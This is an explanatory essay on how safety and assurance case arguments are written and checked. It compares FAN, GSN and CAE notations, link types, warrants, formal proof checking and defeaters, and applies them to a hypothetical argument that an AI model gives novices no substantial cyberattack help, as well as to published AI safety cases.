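One of Holloway's longer examples shows the same thing. A father is deciding whether a college student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a game. One premise is that Tim has a good reputation as a driver, on the grounds that the family has heard no complaints. The argument would sound fairly reassuring without the reasoning line, "inferring a positive from the absence of a negative", which shows how weak this step is.

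An author can also write a reasoning line that explains little. Holloway's examples include "examination of test results" and even "non-deductive reasoning". Under his rules, the line should explain why the premises are sufficient, but a person has to judge whether it does, and he has no plans to automate this check.

### Text or diagrams?

Heavner and Holloway observe that a newcomer to a diagram has to know where to start and what each symbol means before getting to the argument. A newcomer can start at the top of a FAN document and follow most of it without any teaching, though two small exceptions could mislead them. They may not guess the technical meaning of "required", and FAN has no separate category for assumptions. A1 had its own shape in GSN, but in FAN it is one premise among others, so the reader has to notice that no block argues for it.

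Text is easier to search. Searching the FAN version for "{A1}" finds both steps that depend on the tested versions being the deployed ones. Text also works well with version control software, which records every change to a file and can show two versions side by side. Holloway considers ordinary text editors and version control programs sufficient for FAN, and special tools a low priority. If the developer quietly raised the threshold for "substantial help" from 10 percentage points to 20, an auditor comparing the two versions would see one changed line. Because a binding applies everywhere, that change would weaken every claim that uses the term. Diagram software can track changes too, but the auditor would need a tool that can read the file format.

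Diagrams work better than FAN for large arguments. A drawing of one branch shows how deep it goes and where it stops, while FAN's blocks follow one another and the reader has to keep track of the labels. The examples in Holloway's 2023 document are short, and the one based on an aircraft subsystem skips some of the original argument, so they don't show how a full safety case in FAN would read. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) uses FAN but includes a section on visualizing structure. This fits Holloway's prediction that diagrams would continue to be used as an aid. An auditor facing hundreds of claims would probably want both FAN and diagrams.

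### Who uses FAN

Holloway, who invented FAN, knows of at least five organisations that use it internally. He says their work is proprietary and he cannot cite it, so outsiders can't tell whether these are major projects or brief trials. The one independent academic use he cites is a 2023 conference paper by Ibrahim, Durak and colleagues on qualifying software tools. He also reports that nobody has found a deficiency in FAN that demands a change. Experience so far suggests to him that FAN is easy to write and understand, but this is his own impression, and he reports no test with readers.

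Wasson and Holloway use FAN to argue about the Overarching Properties, an aviation framework with a wider following than FAN itself. The framework consists of three properties meant to be sufficient for approving a system. Roughly, its designers have specified the right behaviour, it behaves as specified, and nothing else in it has an unacceptable effect. Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, five of them on systems that use AI. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. But authors can argue for the properties in any notation, so these studies are not in themselves evidence that anyone else has adopted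 FAN.

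## Stating warrants and types of dependency

In the FAN version of the Model M argument, C1 needs both of its premises and C0 needs only one, but the layout is the same for both. Arrows in a diagram are ambiguous in the same way, because they look identical for several kinds of dependency.

### What an arrow can mean

A reader can find out what a link means by asking whether the claim above it would still hold if the statement below it were false.

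| Link type | What happens if the lower statement is false | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| And-link | The claim loses its support | C1 needs both E1 and A1 |
| Or-link | The claim stands as long as another reason holds | C0 needs C1 or C2 |
| Partial support | The claim stands, but with less behind it | A security expert who has used M also thinks it lacks the skill |
| Context | The claim may change its meaning | The definition of "novice" |
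| Shared assumption | Several claims lose their support together | C1 and C2 both need A1 |

"Still stand" means that the rest of the argument would give the reader enough reason to accept the claim. A claim may be true even if the argument for it fails. If Harry was born in Baltimore, Toulmin's argument fails, but Harry may still be a British subject through his parents. Context needs a slightly different question, since a definition can't be false. If the developer changed "novice" to include computer science graduates, C0 would be a different claim, and the old tests might not support it.

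The question doesn't distinguish an or-link from an irrelevant statement. Suppose the developer adds that M is polite. C0 would still be supported without this statement, just as it would be without C1. To tell the two apart, the reader has to remove everything else and ask whether the remaining statement would be enough to support C0. The developer thinks C1 would be, but nobody would think that of politeness. The question is also useful for anything that appears in more than one place. C0 is still supported if either C1 or C2 is removed, but not if A1 is removed, because both C1 and C2 depend on it.

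Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, found links of uncertain meaning in the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. One section covers the review of a program's high-level requirements, which describe what the program has to do. The argument depends mainly on two objectives, that the requirements include everything the wider system needs and that they include nothing else. The section has five more objectives, whose purpose Rushby had to work out. He suggests that some of them only increase confidence in the main two. For example, if the requirements are verifiable, the reviewers are more likely to have checked them correctly. If a diagram used identical arrows for all seven objectives, a reader couldn't tell which ones had this supporting role.

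He makes a similar complaint about GSN diagrams that connect goals directly to lower goals without a strategy. The author presumably has some standard reason in mind but doesn't write it down, so readers may imagine different ones. SCSC's rule that the lower goals are jointly sufficient makes clear what the author is asserting, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the author is right.

Rushby argues that an assumption, although GSN gives it a separate shape, is logically much like any other subclaim in an and-link, since the claim fails if either is false. The practical difference is that the other subclaims may make no sense without the assumption. If every subclaim in a step could assume all the others, two of them could each rely on the other for support, so he proposes that each should rely only on the ones listed before it.

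An or-link is easy to confuse with a backup system. An aircraft may be able to fly on either of its two generators, but its manufacturer can rarely prove that a particular one will work for the whole flight. It can hope to prove that they won't both fail. This takes evidence about both generators and about anything, such as a fire, that could disable them together, so the argument consists of and-links. Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of their stricter version of CAE, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), treats and-links as the normal case and mentions or-links as useful for refuting a claim, where a single fault may be enough.

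By this standard, the developer of Model M has to make at least one of C1 and C2 convincing by itself. If both are only half convincing, they are partial supports, and how much they add up to depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. (Link types also matter to anyone who wants to put a number on confidence: the method in Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, makes use of how the author divided the claims.)

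### The five CAE building blocks

Even when a claim needs all of its subclaims, they may not be enough to establish it. The CAE building blocks, which Bloomfield and Netkachova derived by analysing the structure of real cases, are meant to help with this. The five blocks are decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and the side-warrant (the conditions under which the step works) together to make the claim certain. Where that isn't possible, they want the author to flag the step and take special care over it.

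**Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. An author may divide a system into components, its operation into modes such as "in the air" and "on the ground", or security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The side-warrant must state that the parts cover the whole, and that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. The second condition often fails. As Rushby points out, nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

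Sometimes each part needs a different subclaim. If a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, it is enough for its three subsystems to take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and for passing work between them to take at most 1. Such interactions are easy to forget, but Rushby reprints part of a case study that handles them well. Its claim is that some testing tools work as expected, and its side-warrant is that the tools consist of a program that runs the tests, a program that judges the results, and the interaction between the two. The interaction then gets its own subclaim. An argument divided by hazard similarly has to cover combinations of hazards. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list of decompositions left out decomposition by hazard, since it is among the most common ways to divide a safety argument.

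**Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. Medical device manufacturers use it when they tell the US Food and Drug Administration that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Engineers use it when they draw conclusions about a bridge from a computer model of it. The side-warrant must state that the two things are alike in the respect that matters to the claim. For example, a bridge model with the right weights and stiffnesses can have the wrong colour, unless the claim is about how the bridge looks.

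**Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The system is secure" might become "the system is secure against these six kinds of attack". The side-warrant must state that anything satisfying the precise claim also satisfies the vague one. An author can most easily slip in a claim that is easier to prove at this step, but a reader needs little technical knowledge to compare the two wordings.

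**Calculation** derives a claim from other claims by arithmetic or a mathematical proof. For example, an engineer can calculate a computer's average data retrieval time from the retrieval times of its fast and slow memory and how often it uses each. The side-warrant must state that the formula is the right one and that the numbers measure what it requires.

**Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a document or a set of results. Bloomfield and Rushby make this connection in two steps. The lower step supports a "measured" claim that only describes the evidence, much as SCSC recommends for the goal above a solution. A substitution then connects the measured claim to a "useful" claim about what the evidence means. In their example, the measured claim is that testing reached a certain standard of thoroughness and found no faults, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable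 code.

The second step is rarely certain, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring how strongly the evidence favours the useful claim. One of the measures they list, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

```
log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]
```

The top of the fraction is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without hacking skill has an 80% chance of solving 2 or fewer of the 20 proxy tasks, and a model with the skill has a 10% chance. The ratio is 8, so the result favours C1. But if the tasks are so hard that a skilled model would also have an 80% chance of doing this badly, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the result is not evidence either way. Interpreting a low score therefore requires an estimate of how a dangerous model would have scored.

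### The missing warrants in the Model M argument

The table below supplies the warrants that the developer's steps seem to need. W1 and W2 are the reasons suggested for the empty nodes in the CAE version, and W3 uses the threshold from the FAN version.

| Step | Kind of block | Missing warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From "M in P raises a novice's chance of success by less than 10 percentage points" to C0 | Concretion | W3: Any smaller rise is not substantial help |
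| From C1 to the 10-point claim | Substitution | W4: A model that can't carry out a serious attack can't help a novice much with one |
| From C2 to the 10-point claim | Calculation | W5: A novice who keeps trying gets too little past the filter to matter |
| From E1 to C1 | Evidence incorporation, then substitution | W1: A model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of the tasks |
| From E2 to C2 | Evidence incorporation, then substitution | W2: Real attackers' requests resemble the test requests |

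The developer is using tests of one version to draw a conclusion about another, so the steps from E1 and E2 also need A1, the side-warrant for that substitution. The or-link needs no warrant that C1 and C2 cover everything, since either one is meant to be enough.

W4 looks doubtful once it is written out, because a good textbook may help a novice a great deal even though it can't break into anything itself. If W4 is false, C1 doesn't support C0, no matter how well the developer ran the tests, and the argument depends entirely on the filter.

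W5 has problems too. The filter missed 3% of the test requests. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, a novice who tried 23 times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. So "blocked 970 of 1,000" can't establish C0 without an argument about repeated attempts. The calculation doesn't refute W5, though, because real attempts aren't independent and one answer may not help the novice much. A company director could raise either objection, but would need help with W1 and W2 from someone who knows the tasks and how attackers behave.

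### Walton's critical questions

Even with help available, the director has to know what to ask. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton worked for decades on this problem. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), Walton, Reed and Macagno catalogue patterns of everyday reasoning that are often reasonable but can go wrong, and attach a list of critical questions to each. Four of the patterns turn up constantly in safety cases. The questions here are adapted to that use:

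| Scheme | Its warrant | What to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composition | What is true of the parts is true of the whole | Does this property carry over from parts to wholes? |
| Analogy | What is true of one case is true of a similar case | Do the cases differ in a way that matters? Is there another similar case where it was false? |
| Ignorance | If this were true, we would know by now | How hard did anyone look, and would they have found it? |
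| Expert opinion | What an expert asserts about their own field is probably true | Is this the expert's field? What exactly did they assert, and on what evidence? Do other experts agree? Are they trustworthy? |

W1 is an argument from ignorance because it relies on the testers having looked for hacking skill and not found it. So the director should ask how hard they tried to get M to succeed, such as whether M had the usual hacking tools and more than one attempt. Even a non-specialist would have reason to worry if M had only one attempt and no tools. If the answer is more technical, the director may have to ask an expert whether it is good enough, and can then apply the last row of the table to that expert.

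Yuan and Kelly proposed critical questions specifically for safety cases. Rushby thinks such questions are most useful for templates that cover a whole argument, because it is much harder to write down all the conditions for a template than for a single building block.

### Sorting the claims and arguments in AI safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) draws on a review of 112 studies to classify claims, arguments and evidence. Under its scheme, C1 is an "intrinsic" claim, because it concerns the model itself. C2 is "control-based", because the filter is outside the model. E1 and E2 are both "empirical" evidence, one of seven families. The categories overlap on purpose. For example, an argument that a system is safe because its developer followed a recognised framework counts as both "risk-based" and "normative".

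Lee and colleagues also match each type of argument with a type of reasoning, such as deductive, statistical or analogical. This could help a reader decide which questions to ask, but a wrong label would mislead them. Their table lists intrinsic arguments as deductive, although the accompanying text says that such arguments also rely on empirical reasoning. In their example, the support for concluding that a system can't cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, is that it refused disallowed requests in the scenarios tested. No number of tested scenarios could make that conclusion certain. A newcomer who trusted the label would stop looking for the missing warrant between the tests and the conclusion, where the argument most needs one.

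Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. The main claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The researchers concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

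I doubt the argument supports this. The acceptance limit was a *difference* of at most 5%, but the safety case compares that limit with the new process's total inconsistency rate (2.8%) instead of the difference (−0.2 percentage points). Both numbers are under 5%, so the mistake doesn't change the result here.

But the limit is too loose to support the claim on either reading. A human paired with the AI could be inconsistent 4.5% of the time, 1.5 times as often as two humans, and still pass. The measured gap is also tiny, less than half a bid if the percentages are shares of the 200 bids.

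The largest gap is a substitution without a side-warrant. The figures concern consistency, while the claim also covers safety and fairness. Two reviewers can agree with each other because they share a bias. Procurement policy already accepts two human reviewers, so Lee and colleagues did not argue that this standard is good enough. Yet one fault they found in the 112 studies was comparing a system with a baseline without stating how well the baseline itself had been assured. A reader can find all of these problems without knowing anything about procurement or language models.

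### Drawing the argument in a system card

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. In a 2026 paper, *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to recover the argument from OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Two annotators found 74 claims in the card and worked out which requirements the claims seemed to address. They settled on 22 requirements after about ten hours of meetings with a third expert. The claims were spread very unevenly, with 29 for the requirement about chemical and biological capabilities and one for fairness.

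The researchers then drew justification diagrams, which descend from Toulmin's scheme and have a conclusion at the top, a strategy below it and evidence at the bottom. The diagram for fairness has only three boxes: "GPT-5 is fair", "Benchmarking model biases" and the result of a bias test called BBQ. It makes obvious how little supports the conclusion, especially as the card never defines fairness. But the middle box, like many GSN strategies, contains no reason why the evidence supports the conclusion. The warrant would have to be something like "a model that does well on BBQ is fair in the ways that matter". Khuu and colleagues give grounds for doubting this, citing research that found extra questions were needed about biases specific to Korean culture.

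Their diagram for chemical and biological capabilities is much larger, and it shows a dependency that would be hard to notice in prose. The chemical and biological branches both rest on the claim that OpenAI's safeguards work, which accounts for half of the evidence. The chemical branch's only other support is an assessment against a threshold. Whether that branch could survive a failure of the safeguards depends on the link type. It could if the threshold assessment is enough by itself, but not if the branch needs both the assessment and the safeguards claim.

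The conclusion also doesn't match its support. Khuu and colleagues word the requirement as GPT-5 having little or no chemical or biological capability. Safeguards can't show this, because they can stop people from using a capability without removing it. That would support a claim about risk, but the model may still be highly capable. The mismatch may come from the reconstruction, since OpenAI didn't write the requirement. Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that someone would need to interview the people who wrote the card to find out whether they agree with it. OpenAI could have prevented this uncertainty by stating its own claims and warrants.

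## Checking validity with formal logic

If the developer of Model M supplies the missing warrants, an outsider who knows nothing about hacking can check whether C0 follows from what the developer wrote. The method is to rewrite the argument as if-then rules and then ignore what the words mean.

### The Model M argument as rules

```
1. M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks.
2. The filter blocked 970 of the 1,000 test requests.
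3. The tested versions are the deployed versions.
4. If M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks and the tested versions
   are the deployed versions, then M lacks the skill.
5. If the filter blocked 970 of the 1,000 test requests and the
   tested versions are the deployed versions, then P's filter
   blocks harmful requests.
6. If M lacks the skill, then M in P gives a novice no
   substantial help with a serious cyberattack.
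7. If P's filter blocks harmful requests, then M in P gives a
   novice no substantial help with a serious cyberattack.
```

The next step is to replace each statement with a letter. E and F are the two test results, A is the assumption about versions, S is "M lacks the skill", B is "P's filter blocks harmful requests", and N is C0.

```
1. E
2. F
3. A
4. If E and A, then S
5. If F and A, then B
6. If S, then N
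7. If B, then N
```

To test the argument, a reader ticks every letter that has a line to itself. The reader then finds a rule where every letter before "then" has a tick, ticks the letter after it, and repeats this until no rule adds a tick. If N has a tick, the conclusion follows. In this example, lines 1, 3 and 4 give S, and line 6 then gives N. The filter branch also leads to N, through lines 2, 3, 5 and 7.

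If N has no tick at the end, it doesn't follow from the argument's lines. Suppose the ticked letters are true and all the others are false. Logicians count an if-then statement as false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, and the reader has already ticked the "then" part of every rule whose "if" part is true. So every line is true and N is still false. In the developer's original argument, which had no lines 4 and 5, only E, F and A get ticks, so the gap is between the test results and the claims they are meant to support.

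The rules also keep the link types apart. An and-link is one rule with "and" in it, and an or-link is two rules with the same conclusion. Crossing out a line and ticking again shows what depends on it. (Ticking only works for rules as simple as these. Arguments that use "not" or "every" need other methods, and usually software.)

### One extra premise makes any step valid

Lines 4 and 5 repaired the argument, but the developer didn't have to learn anything new to write them. The same repair works on any step. For any evidence E and claim C, however unrelated, an author can add the premise "if E, then C". That premise is false only if E is true and C is false, so if E and the premise are both true, C must be true, and the step is valid. SCSC's absurd argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue becomes valid once its author adds "if the sky is blue, then the system is safe".

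Any premise the author adds to make the step from E to C valid must imply "if E, then C", so a weaker premise won't work. If X is a premise that makes the step valid, then X and E can't both be true while C is false. This means that whenever X is true, "if E, then C" is true as well.

Making an argument valid therefore takes little work. A FAN author could add line 4 and change "justified" to "required" without running another test. These changes would give the reader a specific sentence to dispute.

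Line 4 only restates the step, though, so it doesn't help anyone decide. The warrant W1, that a model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of the tasks, is more useful because it is about models in general, so someone could test it by giving the tasks to a model already known to have the skill. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) puts this kind of support in GSN's justification oval and makes confidence in the conclusion depend on that justification as well as on the premises.

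### Should every step be deductive?

Safety engineers disagree about whether authors should add such premises. The premises of a deductive step are supposed to guarantee its conclusion, while those of an inductive step only make it likely. Some engineers think safety arguments are inductive by nature. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) argues that the reasoning should be deductive and that all the doubt should be about the premises. He distinguishes "logic doubt", about whether the conclusion follows, from "epistemic doubt", about whether the premises are an accurate and complete account of the system. Software can largely eliminate logic doubt, so reviewers can spend their time on epistemic doubt.

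*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds this view into its standard for side-warrants, which should make every step deductive unless that is impossible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". It follows Natural Language Deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an approximation to a proof, with premises and a conclusion that are plausible rather than certain.

They also accept that early drafts will have inductive steps, and suggest that the software add to each one an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here". In the Model M argument, this claim would appear beside the step from E1 to C1 until the developer wrote W1, and a company director could hardly miss it.

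The strictness of formal logic can improve an argument. In one example, an analyst claims that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore has to say instead that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and that no other failures were observed. A reader can spot this problem without expertise in the system.

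Deductive steps also let a reader put a ceiling on the total doubt. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no more than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false:

```
P(N is false) <= P(line 1 is false) + P(line 3 is false)
                 + P(line 4 is false) + P(line 6 is false)
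```

If a reader's doubts about these lines are 1%, 5%, 20% and 30%, the doubt about N is at most 56%, which is a weak guarantee. The problem is worse for long arguments. If an argument has twenty independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same sum of the premises' doubts for non-deductive steps. This seems to be a mistake unless the gap between premises and conclusion itself counts as a premise. For example, if an argument concluded that a system is safe because the sky is blue, the sum would leave no doubt about the system's safety, since nobody doubts that the sky is blue.

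Graydon (2015) points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that making a step deductive only moves the uncertainty into a premise. Engineers typically argue that they searched for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. Changing the first premise to "we found all the hazards" makes the argument valid, but nobody can be sure of that premise.

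This is true, but the move still helps a non-specialist, because "we found all the hazards" is more obviously a bold claim than "we searched adequately". The drawback is that authors have to write claims they don't quite believe. Line 4, for example, rules out the possibility that a skilled model had bad luck, and a reader who has never heard of Natural Language Deductivism may take it literally.

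### One word with two meanings

An argument can pass the letter test and still be bad because a word changes meaning halfway through. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional Desert Bank. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that if a kind of thing is next to something, so is every example of that kind. From these premises, Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, derives that Desert Bank is next to a river.

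The Model M argument has the same problem with S. The evidence for S in line 4 is that M did badly when it attempted the tasks itself, so there "lacks the skill" can only mean that M can't carry out an attack. In line 6, it also has to mean that M can't coach a novice through one. If S keeps the first meaning and T gets the second, the rules become:

```
4. If E and A, then S
6. If T, then N
```

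The ticks now stop at S. The developer can extend them past S by adding "if S, then T", but this premise, which was hidden when the argument used a single letter, is roughly the doubtful warrant W4, that a model which can't carry out an attack can't help a novice much with one.

Software can't detect that a term has changed meaning between two rules, because it checks only the symbols. A reader can look for any term that appears in two rules and ask whether a single meaning makes both rules true. Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, applies this test to Walton's deliberately bad argument that nobody should ever get married. Its premises are that marrying involves promising to live with someone for life, that nobody can safely predict lifelong compatibility, and that incompatible people can't live together. Wehr wrote the argument out in formal logic,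 and the proof was valid. But the second premise needs "compatible" to mean something demanding, such as getting along well, while the third is true only if it means something like not being a physical danger to each other.

### What a proof checker can find

Rushby tried his approach on Holloway's argument about a control system with three hazards, using a proof checker called PVS. He immediately noticed that the paragraph about how carefully the engineers had developed the software was not properly connected to the rest of the argument. He added rules to connect it, a premise that the three hazards were the only ones, and a rule that a system is safe if it handles each of its hazards. PVS then proved that the system was safe.

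Rushby's translation changed the argument. In Holloway's prose, the evidence about the catastrophic hazard was an analysis that put its probability below one in a million per year. The rule Rushby prints leaves out this figure and counts the hazard as handled if the software met the required development standard. PVS can't check whether a translation is faithful, so a person has to compare the two versions.

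Rushby then imagines reviewers who worry that two of the hazards might occur together. PVS couldn't have raised this worry, since the list of hazards was a premise. In his story:

1. The developers add the combined hazard, with a rule that handling each hazard separately is enough to handle both together. The proof succeeds.
2. The reviewers doubt this rule and switch it off. The proof fails.
3. The developers add a second rule, based on experience with a similar system. The proof succeeds again.
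4. The reviewers doubt that the systems are similar enough and switch this rule off too. The proof fails.
5. The developers reply that the two arguments are surely enough in combination. The reviewers agree and add a premise that at most one of their two objections is correct. The proof succeeds.

Nobody has learned anything new about the control system between steps 4 and 5. The proof succeeds because of the added premise, and the reviewers still need to find out whether the two arguments could both be wrong. The switches are still useful because they show the reviewers that safety now depends on the added premise.

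A proof checker should also look for contradictions. Premises that contradict each other can't all be true, so there is no case where they are all true and the conclusion is false. By definition, any conclusion then follows from them. Suppose the developer of Model M writes in one chapter that the tested versions are the deployed ones, and in another that the company deployed an updated filter without testing it. A program could validly derive either C0 or its opposite from these premises. Rushby recommends automating the search for such contradictions in large arguments.

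*Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic* (Bandur and McDermid, 2015) makes this kind of check available to people who don't use proof checkers. Bandur and McDermid translate part of GSN into logic and work out what has to be true for an argument to be consistent. Each condition justifies a question about the ordinary-language argument, and the reviewer has to be able to answer "yes" to every question. For Model M, a similar question might be whether "deployed version" refers to the same version throughout. Logicians have to do the formal work only once, and reviewers don't see it.

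### Graydon's survey

Graydon examined 20 papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar ones, looking for evidence that this helps in practice. Six of them claimed or implied that checking by machine would justify greater confidence in the conclusions. None had substantial evidence of a benefit, or even that the problem it would solve was common. He credits Rushby with openly calling the benefit a hypothesis that needed testing. Graydon selected the papers alone and read only the first sixty results of very long searches, so he may have missed some.

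According to Graydon, a machine can catch formal fallacies, which remain visible when the words are replaced with meaningless symbols. The textbook he uses lists eight, including using the conclusion as a premise, contradictory premises, and "affirming the consequent" (arguing from "if S, then N" and N to S). But none of the kinds of fallacy that earlier researchers had found in three real safety arguments was strictly formal. Human reviewers might still miss formal fallacies, but Graydon knew of no study that had measured how often they do.

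He weighs this uncertain benefit against the risk that readers will not understand the argument. Managers use a safety argument when they change how a system operates, and engineers use it when they modify the design. Many of them have never studied symbolic logic. If they misunderstand a formal argument, the resulting mistakes could outweigh the ones the software catches. He suggests an experiment to compare how quickly and how well people in these professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

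### Hiding the logic from the reader

The obvious response is to keep the formal version for the computer and give people something else to read. Wehr does this for public controversies such as assisted suicide, and his method would suit safety cases too. The author of an argument has to know logic, but its critics don't. Every symbol whose meaning isn't already defined within the argument comes with a description in ordinary language, which appears when the reader hovers over it, and premises can have English translations. Critics can respond in five ways:

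- They can say that a term is too unclear for them to judge a premise.
- They can object that the author has treated a vague term as a precise one.
- They can ask for proof of a mathematical claim.
- They can reject a premise.
- They can complain that an English translation is misleading.

A company director could use most of these on the Model M argument, starting with the meaning of "skill". Wehr wants readers to be able to judge each premise without looking at the others. He is uneasy about the English translations, because readers will rely on them even though the computer checks only the symbols.

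*Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the CAE diagram and adds formal logic behind it. Its example is again the father deciding whether Tim is a safe enough driver. For each box in the diagram, the person writing the case fills in an object (Tim), a property (safe driver) and an environment (the US). The software turns these into Prolog rules and checks whether the top claim follows and whether any objections remain unresolved. If the check fails, the software prints an explanation that traces the problem to the box responsible. The tool later became part of CLARISSA, a larger toolset funded through a US defence research programme and described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

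The father could use this software without reading any Prolog, but it wouldn't help him much. It encodes the evidence as facts and the steps of the argument as rules, so it doesn't check whether the family's lack of complaints about Tim is a reason to trust his driving. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not even detect that "good driver" and "bad driver" are opposites.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) goes furthest towards removing the need for a human reader. Each test of an AI component produces a machine-readable record with six fields: the property tested, a description, the metric, the result, the evidence and the conditions of the test. A program combines the records and blocks deployment if they don't satisfy the developer's safety policy. Zhao demonstrates this on one illustrative chatbot, which uses a language model to write answers from documents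 it looks up.

The policy requires the chatbot to be "truthful". Zhao defines this with the rule "if T, then D and R", meaning that if the chatbot is truthful (T), then its documents are accurate (D) and its search finds the right ones (R). A reader who ticks D and R still can't tick T, because the rule can only show that a chatbot is not truthful. The deployment check appears to use the rule to show that a chatbot is truthful, which would be affirming the consequent, one of the eight formal fallacies on Graydon's list.

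Reversing the rule would make the step valid, but the new rule would be hard to believe. A chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it, and neither D nor R concerns the language model that writes the answer. Zhao recognises that some qualities, such as ethical acceptability, can't be reduced to metrics, and proposes that an expert sign a written review of them. The program can then confirm that the expert approved the system, but it can't check whether the expert was right.

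## Recording objections and finding the cruxes

A company director might question the claim that Model M lacks hacking skill and get a reassuring answer in a meeting. Unless someone records the exchange, later readers won't know that anyone raised the doubt and can't judge the answer. Several notations therefore let people attach doubts, called defeaters, to an argument and record how each was handled.

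### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by what they attack. The examples here are for the Model M argument:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | A claim | Outside testers got M to take over a replica of a power company's network (against C1) |
| Undermining | Evidence | The scoring program marked some correct solutions as failures (against E1) |
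| Undercutting | A step of reasoning | The tasks are so hard that a skilled model would fail most of them too (against the step from E1 to C1) |

A director can sort objections this way without knowing how to hack, and doing so shows what the developer has to do next. If the outside testers are right, C1 is false. If the scoring program was faulty, the developer can score the tests again, and C1 may still be true. If the tasks are too hard, the score of 2 out of 20 is accurate but provides little information, and the developer needs different tests.

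Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes the same three kinds by whether the critic attacks a premise, the conclusion or the inference. On this definition, the kind can depend on how the developer wrote the argument. Suppose a critic discovers that the deployed filter is newer than the tested one. The developer listed A1 as a premise, so this is an undermining objection. If the developer had left A1 out, it would be an undercutting objection to the step from E2 to C2. A reviewer who can't decide between the two labels has probably found an unstated premise.

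### Eliminative argumentation

Most safety cases collect reasons to believe a claim. In eliminative argumentation, the author instead lists reasons to doubt it and tries to eliminate them one by one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein used the same principle in *Eliminative Induction* to judge how much confidence a safety case deserves.

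Goodenough's example is a claim that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence comes from static analysis, in which a program looks for errors in code without running it. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

```
Claim: The system is acceptably reliable
    Rebutting: Unless the code has errors that static analysis
               can detect
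        Evidence: Static analysis found no such errors
            Undermining: But the analysis overlooked some, because
                - the tools don't detect some errors
                - someone used the tools incorrectly
                - the people who reviewed possible errors missed one
                - nobody analysed part of the code
    Rule: If the code has no such errors, the system is
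          acceptably reliable
        Undercutting: Unless other kinds of error occur too often
```

The engineers could eliminate all four undermining doubts and still have a poor argument, because static analysis doesn't find timing errors, confusing user interfaces or mistakes in the specification. The undercutting doubt at the bottom therefore stays in the record beneath the claim, and it should lower the reader's confidence.

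Suppose new evidence contradicts a claim because M solves 9 of the 20 tasks in a later test. Goodenough lists several possible responses. For Model M, these might be retraining it, narrowing the claim, showing that the new result is wrong (perhaps M had seen the answers), or accepting lower confidence. Readers should watch for narrowed claims in particular. "No substantial help to a novice who has no hacking tools" is much easier to defend than C0, but the two may look alike in a summary.

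Goodenough defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so it rises as the author eliminates doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether the reader already had the doubt. A director who worried that the tasks were too hard should become more confident after a model known to have the skill solves 15 of them. But nobody should become more confident because the developer invented a far-fetched objection and then refuted it.

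BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, used eliminative induction for its 2018 safety certification. The company thinks this made the case more honest, because people could question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. Its earlier cases, which combined GSN with probability calculations, had also satisfied the auditors, so certification doesn't show which method is better.

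### Challenges in GSN

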